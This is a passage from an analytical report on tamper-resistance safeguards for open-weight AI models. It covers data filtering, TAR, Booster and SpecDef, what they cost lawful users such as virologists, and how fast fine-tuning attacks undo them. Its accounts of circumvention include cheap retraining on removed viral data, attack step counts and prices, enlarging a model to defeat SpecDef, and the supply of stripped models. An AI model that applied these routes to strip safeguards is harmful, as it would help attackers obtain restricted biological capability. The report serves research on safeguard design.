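Specialists also fall further behind as models grow. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two gained almost the same amount (0.232 and 0.231). If this holds for larger models, an HIV researcher would get about a third of the benefit of each improvement, while a cancer researcher would get all of it. Each model in the study comes from a single training run, so the exact fractions are uncertain,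 but the gap widened on all three kinds of test. Other researchers have reported the same trend in language models.

Filtering out only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11 percent of the database, compared with 4.8 percent for all viral proteins and their close relatives. In a 650-million-parameter model, the narrow filter still did 63 percent as much damage as the broad one to predictions on viral proteins overall, but the damage from narrow filters stayed largely within the removed families. A developer worried about a few dangerous families could therefore leave researchers who study crop viruses or bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, mostly unaffected.

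The filter for Evo 2, a large model that reads and writes DNA, was broader. It removed the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. These include viruses of people, livestock, crops and fungi, and many of them have never infected a human. A plant pathologist studying a wheat virus therefore loses the relevant genomes, just as someone studying smallpox does. ESM3-open, a protein model, was also trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its predictions about mutations became much worse for viral proteins and only slightly worse for others.

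Nobody can give a comparable figure for the performance Evo 2 lost to filtering. James Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning it on the genomes left out of its training data improves some restricted abilities, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that we don't know how well it would have performed without the filter. Scientists deciding whether to build on Evo 2 therefore can't weigh a measured performance loss against the safety benefit.

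Companies that make general-purpose language models have disclosed even less. Several, including OpenAI, have mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none gave precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked the result. A virologist who gets a poor answer from gpt-oss can't tell from such statements whether a filter is responsible or the model is just bad at virology. She also can't tell whether fine-tuning it on her own papers would fill a deliberate gap.

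### Getting the knowledge back

The easiest remedy is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien's team tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A vaccine researcher could therefore attach the relevant papers, or connect the model to a searchable collection, without training it.

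This probably restores less than the result suggests. The team asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially after being given the summary, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. Comparing ten conflicting trials, or noticing that a method section leaves out an important control, requires background knowledge that no single document supplies. The researcher must also know which papers to look for, which may be what she wanted to ask the model.

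Attackers can also supply a filtered model with the documents it lacks, and blocking this would hurt specialists again. O'Brien's team added circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles the model's internal states when it processes restricted text. The models then failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and they would presumably also fail for a vaccine researcher who supplied the same paper. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

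Retraining restores more. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the missing viral sequences, and the largest caught up with its unfiltered version after 12 to 20 hours of training on one high-end processor, at a cost of less than 80 dollars. At 650 million parameters, the training closed a gap in error of between 0.36 and 0.44 on viral proteins, but raised the error on non-viral proteins by between 0.011 and 0.026. For most virologists, the gain would far outweigh the loss.

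They also fine-tuned the filtered model without first training it on the missing viral sequences. Training on experimental results for non-viral proteins raised its average viral score from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training raised the unfiltered model's score from about 0.26 to about 0.31. The filtered model stayed behind throughout training and finished 0.091 lower. The model that had first caught up on viral sequences did as well as the unfiltered one, so a laboratory is better off training on those sequences before its own task.

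A virologist may not need to restore a model's performance on every viral family. When the team left retroviruses out of the retraining data, performance on the other families recovered at about the same cost. This suggests that a laboratory working on dengue could restore performance on the viruses it studies without restoring it on HIV. Text is harder to divide by family, since one paper on viral evolution may discuss a dozen.

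For language models, the attack that O'Brien's team ran is the best guide to what retraining would take for a specialist, because a vaccine laboratory would do much the same thing. The attack trained the model twice on 24,453 scientific papers, about 305 million tokens in total, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single processor. Assembling the papers is harder. The dataset and its accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien's team argues that the need for good data may hold attackers back more than the computing does. A vaccine laboratory already has its field's literature and people who can judge it, so in this respect filtering favours the lawful user, which few other safeguards do. The advantage is much smaller for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

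The retrained model no longer has the safeguard for the subjects the laboratory restored. That is fine if the model stays on a private server, but it is a problem if the laboratory publishes the model so that others can check its results.

### How much protection does filtering buy?

Specialists might accept these losses more readily if filtering stopped determined attackers, but researchers disagree about how well it does that. *Deep Ignorance* reported that filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of either full fine-tuning or LoRA, but it used one main training recipe and warned that other attacks would probably work better.

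In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues attacked the strictly filtered model using more than one training setting. With one setting, the model failed to reach 60 percent on the WMDP biology test within 510 steps, but with another it passed 60 percent after about 126. The unfiltered version had scored only 52.8 percent on the full test at release, so the attack seems to have done more than restore the performance lost to filtering.

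That is far below 10,000 steps, though the two figures come from different attacks with different measures of success. Under the faster setting, filtering still outlasted the nine other earlier defences in the comparison, including TAR, which gave way after about 66 steps. Part of filtering's lead may be due to the model, since the other defences protected a more capable Llama model that knew more biology to start with.

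As with SpecDef, two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this accounts for the advantage measured in *Deep Ignorance*. When they changed how the filtered model's weights were represented, without changing its answers, it learned the attack data about as well as the unfiltered model. When they changed the unfiltered model's representation, it became slower to train than the filtered one, even though its original training data had included all the restricted documents.

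They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once the representation is taken into account. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. The attacks lasted fewer than 300 steps, with three runs for each condition, and the team limits its finding about the recovery gap to those runs and that step budget. On questions the models had not trained on, the altered filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the ordinary unfiltered model scored 60.0 percent. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but filtering could also still have some effect. A short attack on test questions also may not be a good measure of how long it takes to teach a model a whole field.

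Rosati and colleagues' theoretical argument is stronger, but it concerns guarantees. They prove that removing harmful information from a model can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. The remaining documents may have taught the model enough related biology to learn the rest quickly, and speed also depends on how the weights respond to training. So a clean dataset doesn't prove tamper resistance. Filtering may still slow many real attackers, but developers can only establish by how much by testing attacks on the finished model.

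The protein results also suggest that filtering gives only modest protection, since retraining was quick and cheap. If retraining restores knowledge that easily in language models too, specialists who can fine-tune also lose less, because they can run the same training as an attacker. The full loss then falls on people who use the model as released, such as a hospital doctor who asks it about a rare viral infection and has never fine-tuned a model.

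## Does aiming at a weaker attacker cost less?

None of the safeguards tested so far reliably stops a determined attacker, and most of them burden lawful users in some way. A developer might therefore try to guard only against hobbyists or accidents, expecting a weaker safeguard to burden lawful users less. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it properly.

Part of it is true by definition. Let C(T) be the smallest cost to lawful users at which any safeguard keeps a model's harmfulness below a chosen limit against every attacker up to tier T. A safeguard that meets this standard for a skilled practitioner also meets it for a hobbyist, because the practitioner can run the hobbyist's scripts too. So

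C(hobbyist) ≤ C(skilled practitioner)

We can't tell from this inequality how large the difference is. It is zero if the least burdensome safeguard that stops a hobbyist also stops a practitioner, and infinite if no safeguard stops the practitioner. The inequality also applies to the best possible safeguards, but developers can use only the ones they have found.

### TamperBench's weakened attack

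Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing this with TamperBench, their toolkit for attacking safeguards. The designers of several defences had assumed weaker attackers than TamperBench's, so the team also tried a weakened form of harmful LoRA fine-tuning. It ran for at most 64 steps, and 2 percent of the training data was harmful. At 16 examples per step, the model would see about 20 harmful examples in total.

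The team applied two defences, Booster and a reimplementation of TAR called TAR-V, to three eight-billion-parameter models. The procedure had three stages:

1. Try 40 versions of the weak attack on each undefended model and keep the most harmful.
2. Try 30 combinations of settings for each defence and keep the one that leaves the model least harmful after that attack.
3. Search again for the best weak attack and the best full-strength attack against the resulting model.

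Hossain and colleagues single out three of the six combinations of defence and model. The table shows harmfulness after the weak attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence and model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Booster almost eliminated the harm on one model but left most of it on another, so a developer couldn't assume that a good result on one model would hold for others.

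In five of the six combinations, the tuned defence also lowered the MMLU-Pro score less than the default settings did. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 14 points with default settings and 8 with tuned ones. For TAR-V on Llama-3-8B, the loss fell from 13 points to 7. The remaining losses are still large for protection against 20 harmful examples. Eight points is almost a quarter of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's above-chance score.

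The full-strength LoRA attack defeated every version. Harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with both default and tuned settings.

### Why the saving may have nothing to do with the target

Better tuning, rather than aiming at a weaker attacker, could explain the whole difference of about six points in general ability, because the experiment changed both at once. The default settings came from the defences' original papers, whose developers had chosen them for other models and other tests, not to stop TamperBench's full-strength attack. The default versions therefore weren't aimed at a stronger attacker. Booster's designers were worried about customers whose data contains some harmful examples, which is close to the weakened attack.

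The search also chose settings only to minimise harmfulness after the attack, so the smaller losses in general ability were a by-product. This suggests that the defaults suited these models badly. A search that also optimised for general ability might find settings that reduce it less, so 8 points isn't necessarily the smallest loss that Booster's protection requires either.

Nobody tuned a defence against the full-strength attack, so we don't know whether Booster or TAR-V could have done better against it, or how much general ability the model would have lost as a result.

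The missing experiment would use the same defences, models and number of trials, and change only the attack that the defence is tuned to resist. The attacks could be 64 steps with 2 percent harmful data, 256 steps with 20 percent, and 1,024 steps with only harmful data. For every combination of settings, the tester would record harmfulness after the attack, general ability at release and performance on a harmless fine-tuning task. The tester would then fix a level of protection, such as harmfulness of no more than 0.2, and find the smallest loss of performance needed to reach it against each attack. Losses of 3, 5 and 20 points, from the weakest attack to the strongest, would mean that tuning for a weaker attack preserves much more performance, while losses of 7, 8 and 9 would mean that it makes little difference.

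With two defences, three models, three targets and 30 settings, the tester would have to train 540 defended models. Because TAR is so demanding, a first version of the test might have to use smaller models.

The weakened attack, in which only twenty of every thousand training examples are harmful, is also weaker than what a hobbyist would do. A hobbyist who downloads a public dataset of harmful examples will probably train on nothing else. A mix with so few harmful examples looks more like customer conversations that a company hasn't cleaned.

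There may be little difference between the damage hobbyists and better-equipped attackers can do. When Hossain and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples, the best of 70 trials reached a harmfulness of about 0.63. With 3,000 examples, it reached about 0.7. An attacker with little data can therefore already do most of the damage to an unprotected model. A safeguard aimed at mid-level attackers would have to create a gap between weaker and stronger attackers that barely exists without it.

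### TAR at different strengths

TAR's developers published results at two strengths, which differ in how much weight training gives to tamper resistance. Both versions restrict biology.

| Version | General accuracy | Points lost | Restricted questions right, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3% | 0 | 70.5% |
| TAR, weight 1 | 62.5% | 4.8 | 39.9% |
| TAR, weight 4 | 54.7% | 12.6 | 35.2% |

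The lighter version lowered the attackers' average score by 30.6 points and general accuracy by 4.8, or about 0.16 points of accuracy per point of protection. The heavier version lowered the attackers' score by another 4.7 points and accuracy by another 7.8, or about 1.7 points per point of protection, roughly ten times as much. The lighter version also lowered general accuracy less than TAR's first phase does alone (7.6 points), presumably because the second phase's training on harmless text repairs some of the damage.

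This is the best available evidence that lawful users lose most when a developer tries to gain the last bit of resistance. Both versions were trained against the same simulated attacks and tested against the same 26 attacks, so the table shows what lawful users lose when protection against one group of attackers increases. It doesn't compare attacker tiers.

The length of the simulated attack is a better proxy for the attacker's tier. TAR's developers tried four lengths and published how the attacker's loss changed during a test attack for each, but they gave no scores for general ability. Those scores would have done much to settle whether defending against a stronger attacker makes a model worse for lawful users. The developers describe longer simulations as trading computing power for robustness. If that were the only trade-off, the model's developer would pay for the extra computing and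 users would lose nothing.

A model that resists a stronger attack also doesn't always resist a weaker one. TAR's training simulated only full fine-tuning, and the finished models varied in how well they withstood LoRA, which is cheaper and more popular with hobbyists. Attackers may not need to train at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that cheap methods without training raised harmful compliance in models protected by TAR or SEAM from below 10 percent in most tests to between 16 and 96 percent.

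### Accidents and attackers

In their work on SpecDef, which makes a model hard to train on any data, Rosati and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a developer might want a safeguard. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. A company might erode a model's refusals while training it on ordinary data, or a model might pick up unsafe behaviour because its training happened to reward it. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skill and money try to remove the safeguard.

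The division between accidental and deliberate removal of safeguards depends on intent, whereas the ranking of attackers depends mostly on skill and resources. Experts and hobbyists can each do either. The division matters for cost because a safeguard against accidents only has to survive training that nobody has optimised to defeat it. The person doing the training would usually be glad to keep the model's refusals.

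Protection in the safety regime can place little burden on fine-tuners. CRL, for example, made harmless fine-tuning somewhat safer with almost no loss of general ability. SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues recommend mainly for this same regime, is a far greater burden for a business that wants to fine-tune, because it prevents accidents by blocking the training in which they would happen. Evidently, how a safeguard works can matter more to lawful users than how strong an attacker it targets.

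### A cost the expert escapes

SpecDef hinders training by enlarging some of the factors by which the model's weight matrices stretch their inputs. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands this can shrink the enlarged factors again by making the model bigger. If the largest factor is M, a model about k times the size can bring it down to

M^(1/k)

With M at one million, doubling the model's size reduces the factor to 1,000, and tripling it reduces the factor to 100. Suppose that training works again once the factor is down to 100. The attacker then needs

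k = log M / log 100

so k is 3 for a factor of one million and 6 for a factor of one trillion. The developer can make M enormous at almost no expense, but squaring it only doubles the attacker's bill.

In a test on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer protected, undoing the protection required a model about 4 times as large when the multiplier was 100,000, and about 10 times as large when it was 10 million. With the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A good home computer can handle that, but for the largest open-weight models, needing several times as much memory could mean renting several more machines.

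Rosati and colleagues apply this limit to any method that works by slowing harmful training, but their proof covers only methods that raise curvature through the weight matrices, under standard assumptions about the network. They extend the limit to all other such methods by arguing that the alternatives, such as starting the model at a bad local minimum, don't work well in practice. That argument leaves open the possibility that someone will find a better alternative.

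Ordinary skill isn't enough to get past SpecDef. In tests with each of three optimizers designed to cope with high curvature, training still diverged at high enough multipliers. An attacker therefore needs to know about one particular result, which is now public, and be able to apply it.

The legal-aid office is unlikely to have that knowledge. If it follows a standard tutorial, its training run will diverge and it will have no letter-sorting model. An expert, the person the developer was worried about, would only be delayed. If the slowdown is the same as in the small test, a one-hour job would take just under three hours. The office could hire someone to undo the protection, but it would be paying to remove a safeguard it might have been happy to keep.

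Rosati and colleagues accept that even a safeguard that forces attackers to have a large training budget deters only those with little skill or money, and would not stop a state from developing weapons. Aiming such a safeguard at weaker attackers doesn't make it hinder lawful users any less, because most of those users are no more skilled than the attackers it stops.

### What would breaking a safeguard have to cost?

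A 2026 forum post on open-weight safeguards and biological risk tries to put prices on the higher rungs of the ladder. It estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*, on a model of about seven billion parameters, cost about $200. It then asks how expensive a safeguard must be to break today if it is to stay beyond an attacker's budget for several years:

cost today ≥ budget × (yearly fall in costs)^years

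The post assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance 3-fold each year and that better hardware makes computing 1.4 times cheaper. Together, costs fall 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold a year. To keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, breaking the safeguard today must cost

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000

which the post gives as about $700,000. That is roughly 3,700 times the $200 starting point. With hardware progress alone, the figure is $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,400, or 137 times the starting point.

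Larger models may be more expensive to attack. The post describes this with a power law:

cost = $200 × (N / 7 billion)^k

where N is the number of parameters. If a larger model needs the same number of steps and each step costs proportionally more, k is 1. The attack then costs $2,000 at 70 billion parameters and $20,000 at 700 billion. This comes close to the lower requirement but is only a thirty-seventh of the higher one, which would need k to be about 1.8. The post suspects that k is below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out missing knowledge from related subjects.

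Several of these assumptions are doubtful, including the $200 figure. The filtered model withstood the $200 attack, so breaking it that way would cost more. But the faster attack by Rosati and colleagues needed only about 126 steps, which suggests that the true price could be a few dollars, although they measured success differently.

The 4.2-fold rate probably exaggerates how quickly the price of an attack will fall. Its algorithmic part describes how much less computing it takes to train a new model to a given standard. Someone fine-tuning an existing model can't change its size and design, so most of that progress doesn't help. The hardware rate seems a better guide, which makes $27,400 a more sensible target than $741,000. Better attacks could still bring the price down faster than either rate, as the result with 126 steps suggests.

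The faster rate does apply to an attacker who gives up on tampering and trains an equivalent model. The post estimates that training Evo 2, the large DNA model, costs about $10 million. If that cost fell 4.2-fold a year, it would be about $135,000 after three years and less than $8,000 after five. Someone with $10,000 could then train an equivalent model, however hard Evo 2's safeguards were to remove.

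The estimate also leaves out the expert data, which may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Failed attempts add to the cost too, since forty trials at $200 each come to $8,000. But if the first attacker publishes the result, the second pays nothing. The barrier therefore has to exceed the budget of the best-funded attacker who is willing to share, which could be far more than $10,000. According to the post itself, $10,000 is unlikely to deter anyone who can afford the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

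Some lawful users would have to pay these sums too. A vaccine laboratory that wants to restore the biology missing from a filtered model would pay about as much for computing as the attacker. The laboratory could easily afford $200, but it would need a grant for $27,400, and most academic groups would give up at $741,000. For users whose work is this close to the restricted subject, costs rise with the attacker's tier, almost dollar for dollar. The legal-aid office doesn't need the missing biology, so a more durable filter could leave its costs unchanged.

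### When AI agents do the engineering

All of this assumes that the attacker tiers remain distinct. The forum post argues that AI agents, models that carry out multi-step work such as writing and running code, are reducing the expertise an attack requires. If an agent can do the engineering, tamper resistance depends mostly on how much money the attacker has to spend.

Safeguards aimed at attackers of middling skill look most exposed to coding agents. A skilled practitioner differs from a hobbyist mainly in being able to write training code, try many settings and fix what goes wrong, and coding agents are good at all of these. Ordinary software can already do some of this. In TamperBench, a program chooses each trial's settings based on earlier results, so nobody has to understand why a setting works. An agent that can turn a published paper into working code would also weaken SpecDef's protection,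 which depends on attackers not knowing how to apply one theorem.

AI agents would narrow the gap between weak and well-funded attackers but not close it. An agent can't supply money for computing and may not be able to find scarce expert data. Companies that host agents can refuse to help with an attack or block the account, although an attacker could use an open-weight agent whose refusals someone has already removed. Well-funded teams would keep their advantage in subject knowledge and laboratory work longer than their advantage in programming.

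Agents would help legitimate fine-tuners in the same way. The legal-aid office might need twelve attempts to find settings that work for a safeguarded model. An agent could make those attempts overnight without taking up staff time, though the office would still have to pay for the computing.

If agents do make hobbyists as capable as practitioners, aiming safeguards only at hobbyists will no longer spare lawful users anything, because even someone who has never trained a model could ask an agent to do it. Accidents would remain a separate and easier target, because a business that erodes its model's refusals by mistake isn't trying to remove them. For deliberate attacks, computing budget and access to data would define tiers better than skill. A tester could give the same capable agent $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to spend on attacking each safeguarded model, and measure what lawful users lose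 at each level of protection.

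## Do the costs drive users to unprotected models?

A user who dislikes what a safeguard has done to a model can usually download a different model the same afternoon. Some people therefore argue that costly safeguards defeat themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. The safeguard makes the model weaker or harder to fine-tune.
2. A model of similar ability without the safeguard exists.
3. Users notice the difference and can afford to move.
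4. The safeguard then protects fewer people than its developer intended.

Whether users would notice a safeguard's drawbacks depends on the method. Anyone comparing test scores would see that TAR's biosecurity version lost 12.6 points, but many would miss the 1.7 points lost to strict data filtering. With SpecDef, users would notice only when their first training run failed.

### Nobody has run the direct test

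No leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose open-weight model with strong tamper resistance, so there is no direct evidence on whether users would leave such a model for an unprotected one. Hossain and colleagues broke all 21 models they attacked. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models with their safeguards deliberately removed, describes one uploader who published such versions of models from 72 families in 79 days. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective.

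The biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open are closer to suitable test cases. Both were released with viral data removed from their training sets, and many of their potential users are the specialists who most need that data. But nobody seems to have counted how many virologists chose another model as a result.

A developer could test whether a safeguard drives users away by releasing the same model with and without it and comparing downloads, but this would give attackers the unprotected version. A safer test would be to restrict the model's knowledge of a harmless subject, such as chess, and see whether people with no interest in chess still avoid the restricted model.

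### How close the substitutes are

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models. Its download counts up to 23 May 2026 show that most size classes have at least two popular models from different developers.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Most downloaded | Downloads (millions) | Nearest model from another developer | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
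| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 | Llama-3.2-1B | 68.6 |
| 7–9 | Llama-3.1-8B | 152.4 | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8 |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6 |
| 50–100 | Llama-3.1-70B | 21.6 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3 |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 | Mixtral-8x22B | 6.1 |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 |

To measure ability, Lambert and Brand use Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones there in December 2024 and stayed ahead, but by much less than their lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand think this makes sense because people tend to pick whichever open model is best, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. If so, even a modest drop in capability could lose a model many of its users, at least if the model would otherwise have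 been near the top.

Licences and hardware are often minor obstacles to switching models. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about new models, noted in July that Alibaba's recent Qwen models and those from Z.ai all had standard permissive licences. He had run two of them on his laptop, one with 106 billion parameters.

Fine-tuners have also changed their preferred base model quickly. Mistral's models accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026, when Qwen had 69 percent. These figures show where people start new projects. A firm with a working model may well have kept it, because switching means retraining and rechecking the results. A LoRA file made for one base model also generally won't fit another, since its matrices have to match the weights they modify.

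People who only send prompts to a hosted model can switch models faster. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's ten most-used open models, so zero means no Meta model was among them. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had a 27.2 percent share by January 2026.

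### The place of Chinese models

The main alternative to an American open model is now a Chinese one. Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from a Chinese trade-promotion body. According to Constellation Research, Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined.

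China's overall share of downloads is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 17 to about 56 percent, but all three sources put it ahead of the United States. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives China 17.1 percent and the United States 15.8 percent for models created in the year to August 2025. It includes image and speech models and counts only one download per user per day. Hugging Face gives China 41 percent for a more recent year. Lambert and Brand's totals, which cover only language models, imply that China had about 56 percent of all downloads between late 2023 and March 2026.

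This migration is poor evidence that safeguards drive users away, because Llama's refusals were no more resistant to tampering than Qwen's. The change also has simpler explanations. Qwen comes in many sizes (the Qwen3 family alone has 66 models), Alibaba updates it often, and the best Chinese models have scored higher. Lambert and Brand similarly attribute Llama 3's earlier success to its licence and range of sizes.

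A developer can't count on users from its own country to stay with its models. Interconnects reports that many American startups build on large Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fine-tuned one to produce its own coding model, Composer. An American developer that added a burdensome safeguard would risk losing such customers to Chinese competitors, unless those competitors added one too.

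### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-documented case of users objecting to a filter involves an image model. In November 2022, the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which turns written descriptions into pictures, after filtering adult images out of its training data. Version 1.5 was about a month old and remained free to download. The Decoder reported that users protested. Its account suggests that the company added the filter because it worried about a model that had learned from both adult content and pictures of children.

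The release changed several things at once. Users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, to a prompt no longer gave them his style, and pictures of celebrities became harder to make. Fortune (2022), citing what Stability AI's founder Emad Mostaque had told The Verge, attributed these changes to the way the new version encoded its input, not to the filter. Artnet News reports that version 2.0 also had sharper output and better tools for editing pictures, but that most of the attention went to what the update prevented. Someone who went back to version 1.5 might have missed the nudity, the celebrities or Rutkowski's style, and only going back for the nudity would count as a response to the safeguard.

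About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the company had "listened to our users". The new filter still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives. Stability AI trained version 2.0 further with the new filter setting and reported better anatomy and hands, along with good images of people. The first filter had probably removed many ordinary photographs of people, so a restriction on nudity made the model worse even for an illustrator drawing a fully clothed family. A biology filter that removes papers on inactivated vaccines affects a vaccine researcher in much the same way.

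Complaints may therefore affect a safeguard before many users have left. Stability AI kept the adult-content restriction and loosened the part that hurt lawful users most, which was probably an improvement. A developer that couldn't make its safeguard more precise would have had to choose between weakening it and putting up with the complaints.

The number of users who stayed with version 1.5 is harder to estimate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. Two new copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are in the top ten, with 2.4 and 1.1 percent of downloads. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first with 2.8 percent. So version 1.5 was still heavily used almost three years after its release.

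That doesn't show that version 1.5 beat version 2.0 because of the filter. The ranking excludes older uploads, so the original copies of version 2.0 couldn't have appeared on it, however popular they were. Some of the downloads may also come from software that loads version 1.5 automatically. The study excludes older uploads partly to avoid counting such traffic, but it still counts new copies of old models. Version 1.5 also had a growing collection of add-ons. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes communities that built libraries of artistic styles for Stable Diffusion models, and a hobbyist with fifty styles made for version 1.5 would have had a good reason to stay with it even if version 2.0 had had no filter.

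### gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models had a much better reception. Willison called them "very impressive" on their release day, 5 August 2025. By May 2026, the smaller one was the most-downloaded model in its size class, and the larger one had six times as many downloads as its nearest competitor. Lambert and Brand also compare each model with the tenth-most-downloaded model of its size at the same age. Gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as that model after a week and 20 times as many after six months, so interest in it lasted well beyond the launch.

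OpenAI's open-weight models became popular despite their data filtering and refusal training. But their popularity is weak evidence of how users would respond to tamper resistance, because users who found the refusals annoying could train them out and keep the model. The models also had advantages unrelated to safety, including a famous developer and, for the larger one, few popular rivals of the same size.

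People download gpt-oss much more than they build on it. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives between May 2025 and March 2026, well ahead of everyone except Qwen. OpenAI's share must therefore have been well under a tenth, even though its monthly downloads had passed those of all Mistral's models combined. A critic of safeguards might take this as a sign that gpt-oss is hard to fine-tune.

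But DeepSeek, which isn't known for strict safeguards, shows the same pattern. Its models have few derivatives relative to their heavy use, probably because they are too large for most people to train. Size probably explains most of OpenAI's low share too. The smaller gpt-oss model has about 20 billion parameters, while models below 10 billion account for roughly three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Comparing how well people can fine-tune gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model of similar size on the same harmless tasks would settle the question better than any count of derivatives.

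### The supply of stripped models

Users can avoid a safeguard without switching to another developer's model if somebody has already removed it. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for models whose uploaders had deliberately removed the safeguards, and found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which can run on an ordinary computer.

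Uploaders published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates making them appeared, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Deleting an original has little effect once others have copied it. One account that had published 936 compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face, but many copies of the same models remain under other names.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), an earlier count, found 8,608 such models. According to 10a Labs' summary, these models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests, so some still refuse fairly often. The top 5 percent of producers made 60 percent of the models.

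These figures are rough because 10a Labs counted uploads rather than distinct sets of weights, used a language model to sort them, and did not check a sample by hand. The counts also don't measure how many people use each model.

Some of the demand for stripped models comes from people with lawful aims. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend a stripped model. It classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37 percent, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. A security tester whose model refuses to discuss a vulnerability has an obvious reason to use one that will. The reason for using a stripped model to process documents is less clear, but other models might refuse tasks such as summarising a police report.

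Some of this demand is commercial. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid a well-known producer of stripped models to make one from a Mistral model. It charges 20 cents per million input tokens for access to an uncensored model. Others have republished the commissioned model 73 times. Lawful customers who pay for unrestricted models therefore help supply attackers with them.

All of these models had safeguards that were easy to remove, and were stripped of them. Strong tamper resistance would make copies of a new model without safeguards rarer or less capable, but would not affect the thousands of unprotected models already in circulation.

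### What switching does to the protection

Users who leave a safeguarded model lose its protection against accidents. Let a₀ be the share of fine-tuning projects that would end up without working refusals if the developer had added no safeguard, and aₛ the share with the safeguard. If a fraction s of users switch to a substitute, where the share is aᵤ, the overall share is

(1 − s) aₛ + s aᵤ

Suppose that a₀ is 10 percent and aₛ is 3 percent, and that 400 of every 1,000 projects switch. If the substitute is as prone to accidents as the developer's own model would have been without the safeguard, 18 of the 600 projects that stay lose their refusals, as do 40 of the 400 that switch. The total is 58, compared with 100 if the developer had done nothing, so switching reduces the safeguard's benefit but does not reverse it.

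The safeguard makes things worse overall only if users move to something less safe than the model they would otherwise have had. It then does net harm once the share of users who switch exceeds

s = (a₀ − aₛ) / (aᵤ − aₛ)

If users leave for a model where 15 percent of projects lose their refusals (aᵤ = 15 percent), the break-even point is 7/12, or 58 percent, and few safeguards would drive away that many people. But if they move to a stripped model, which has no refusals to begin with, aᵤ is close to 100 percent and the break-even point falls to 7/97, or about 7 percent. These rates are invented, but they suggest that where users go matters at least as much as how many leave. Users frustrated by refusals would be more likely to choose a stripped model than those frustrated by slow training, who would probably choose another mainstream model.

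Attackers are a separate matter, because what they can do doesn't depend on whether lawful users stay. An attacker will take the cheaper of two routes:

effective barrier = min(circumvention cost, cost of using the best unprotected substitute)

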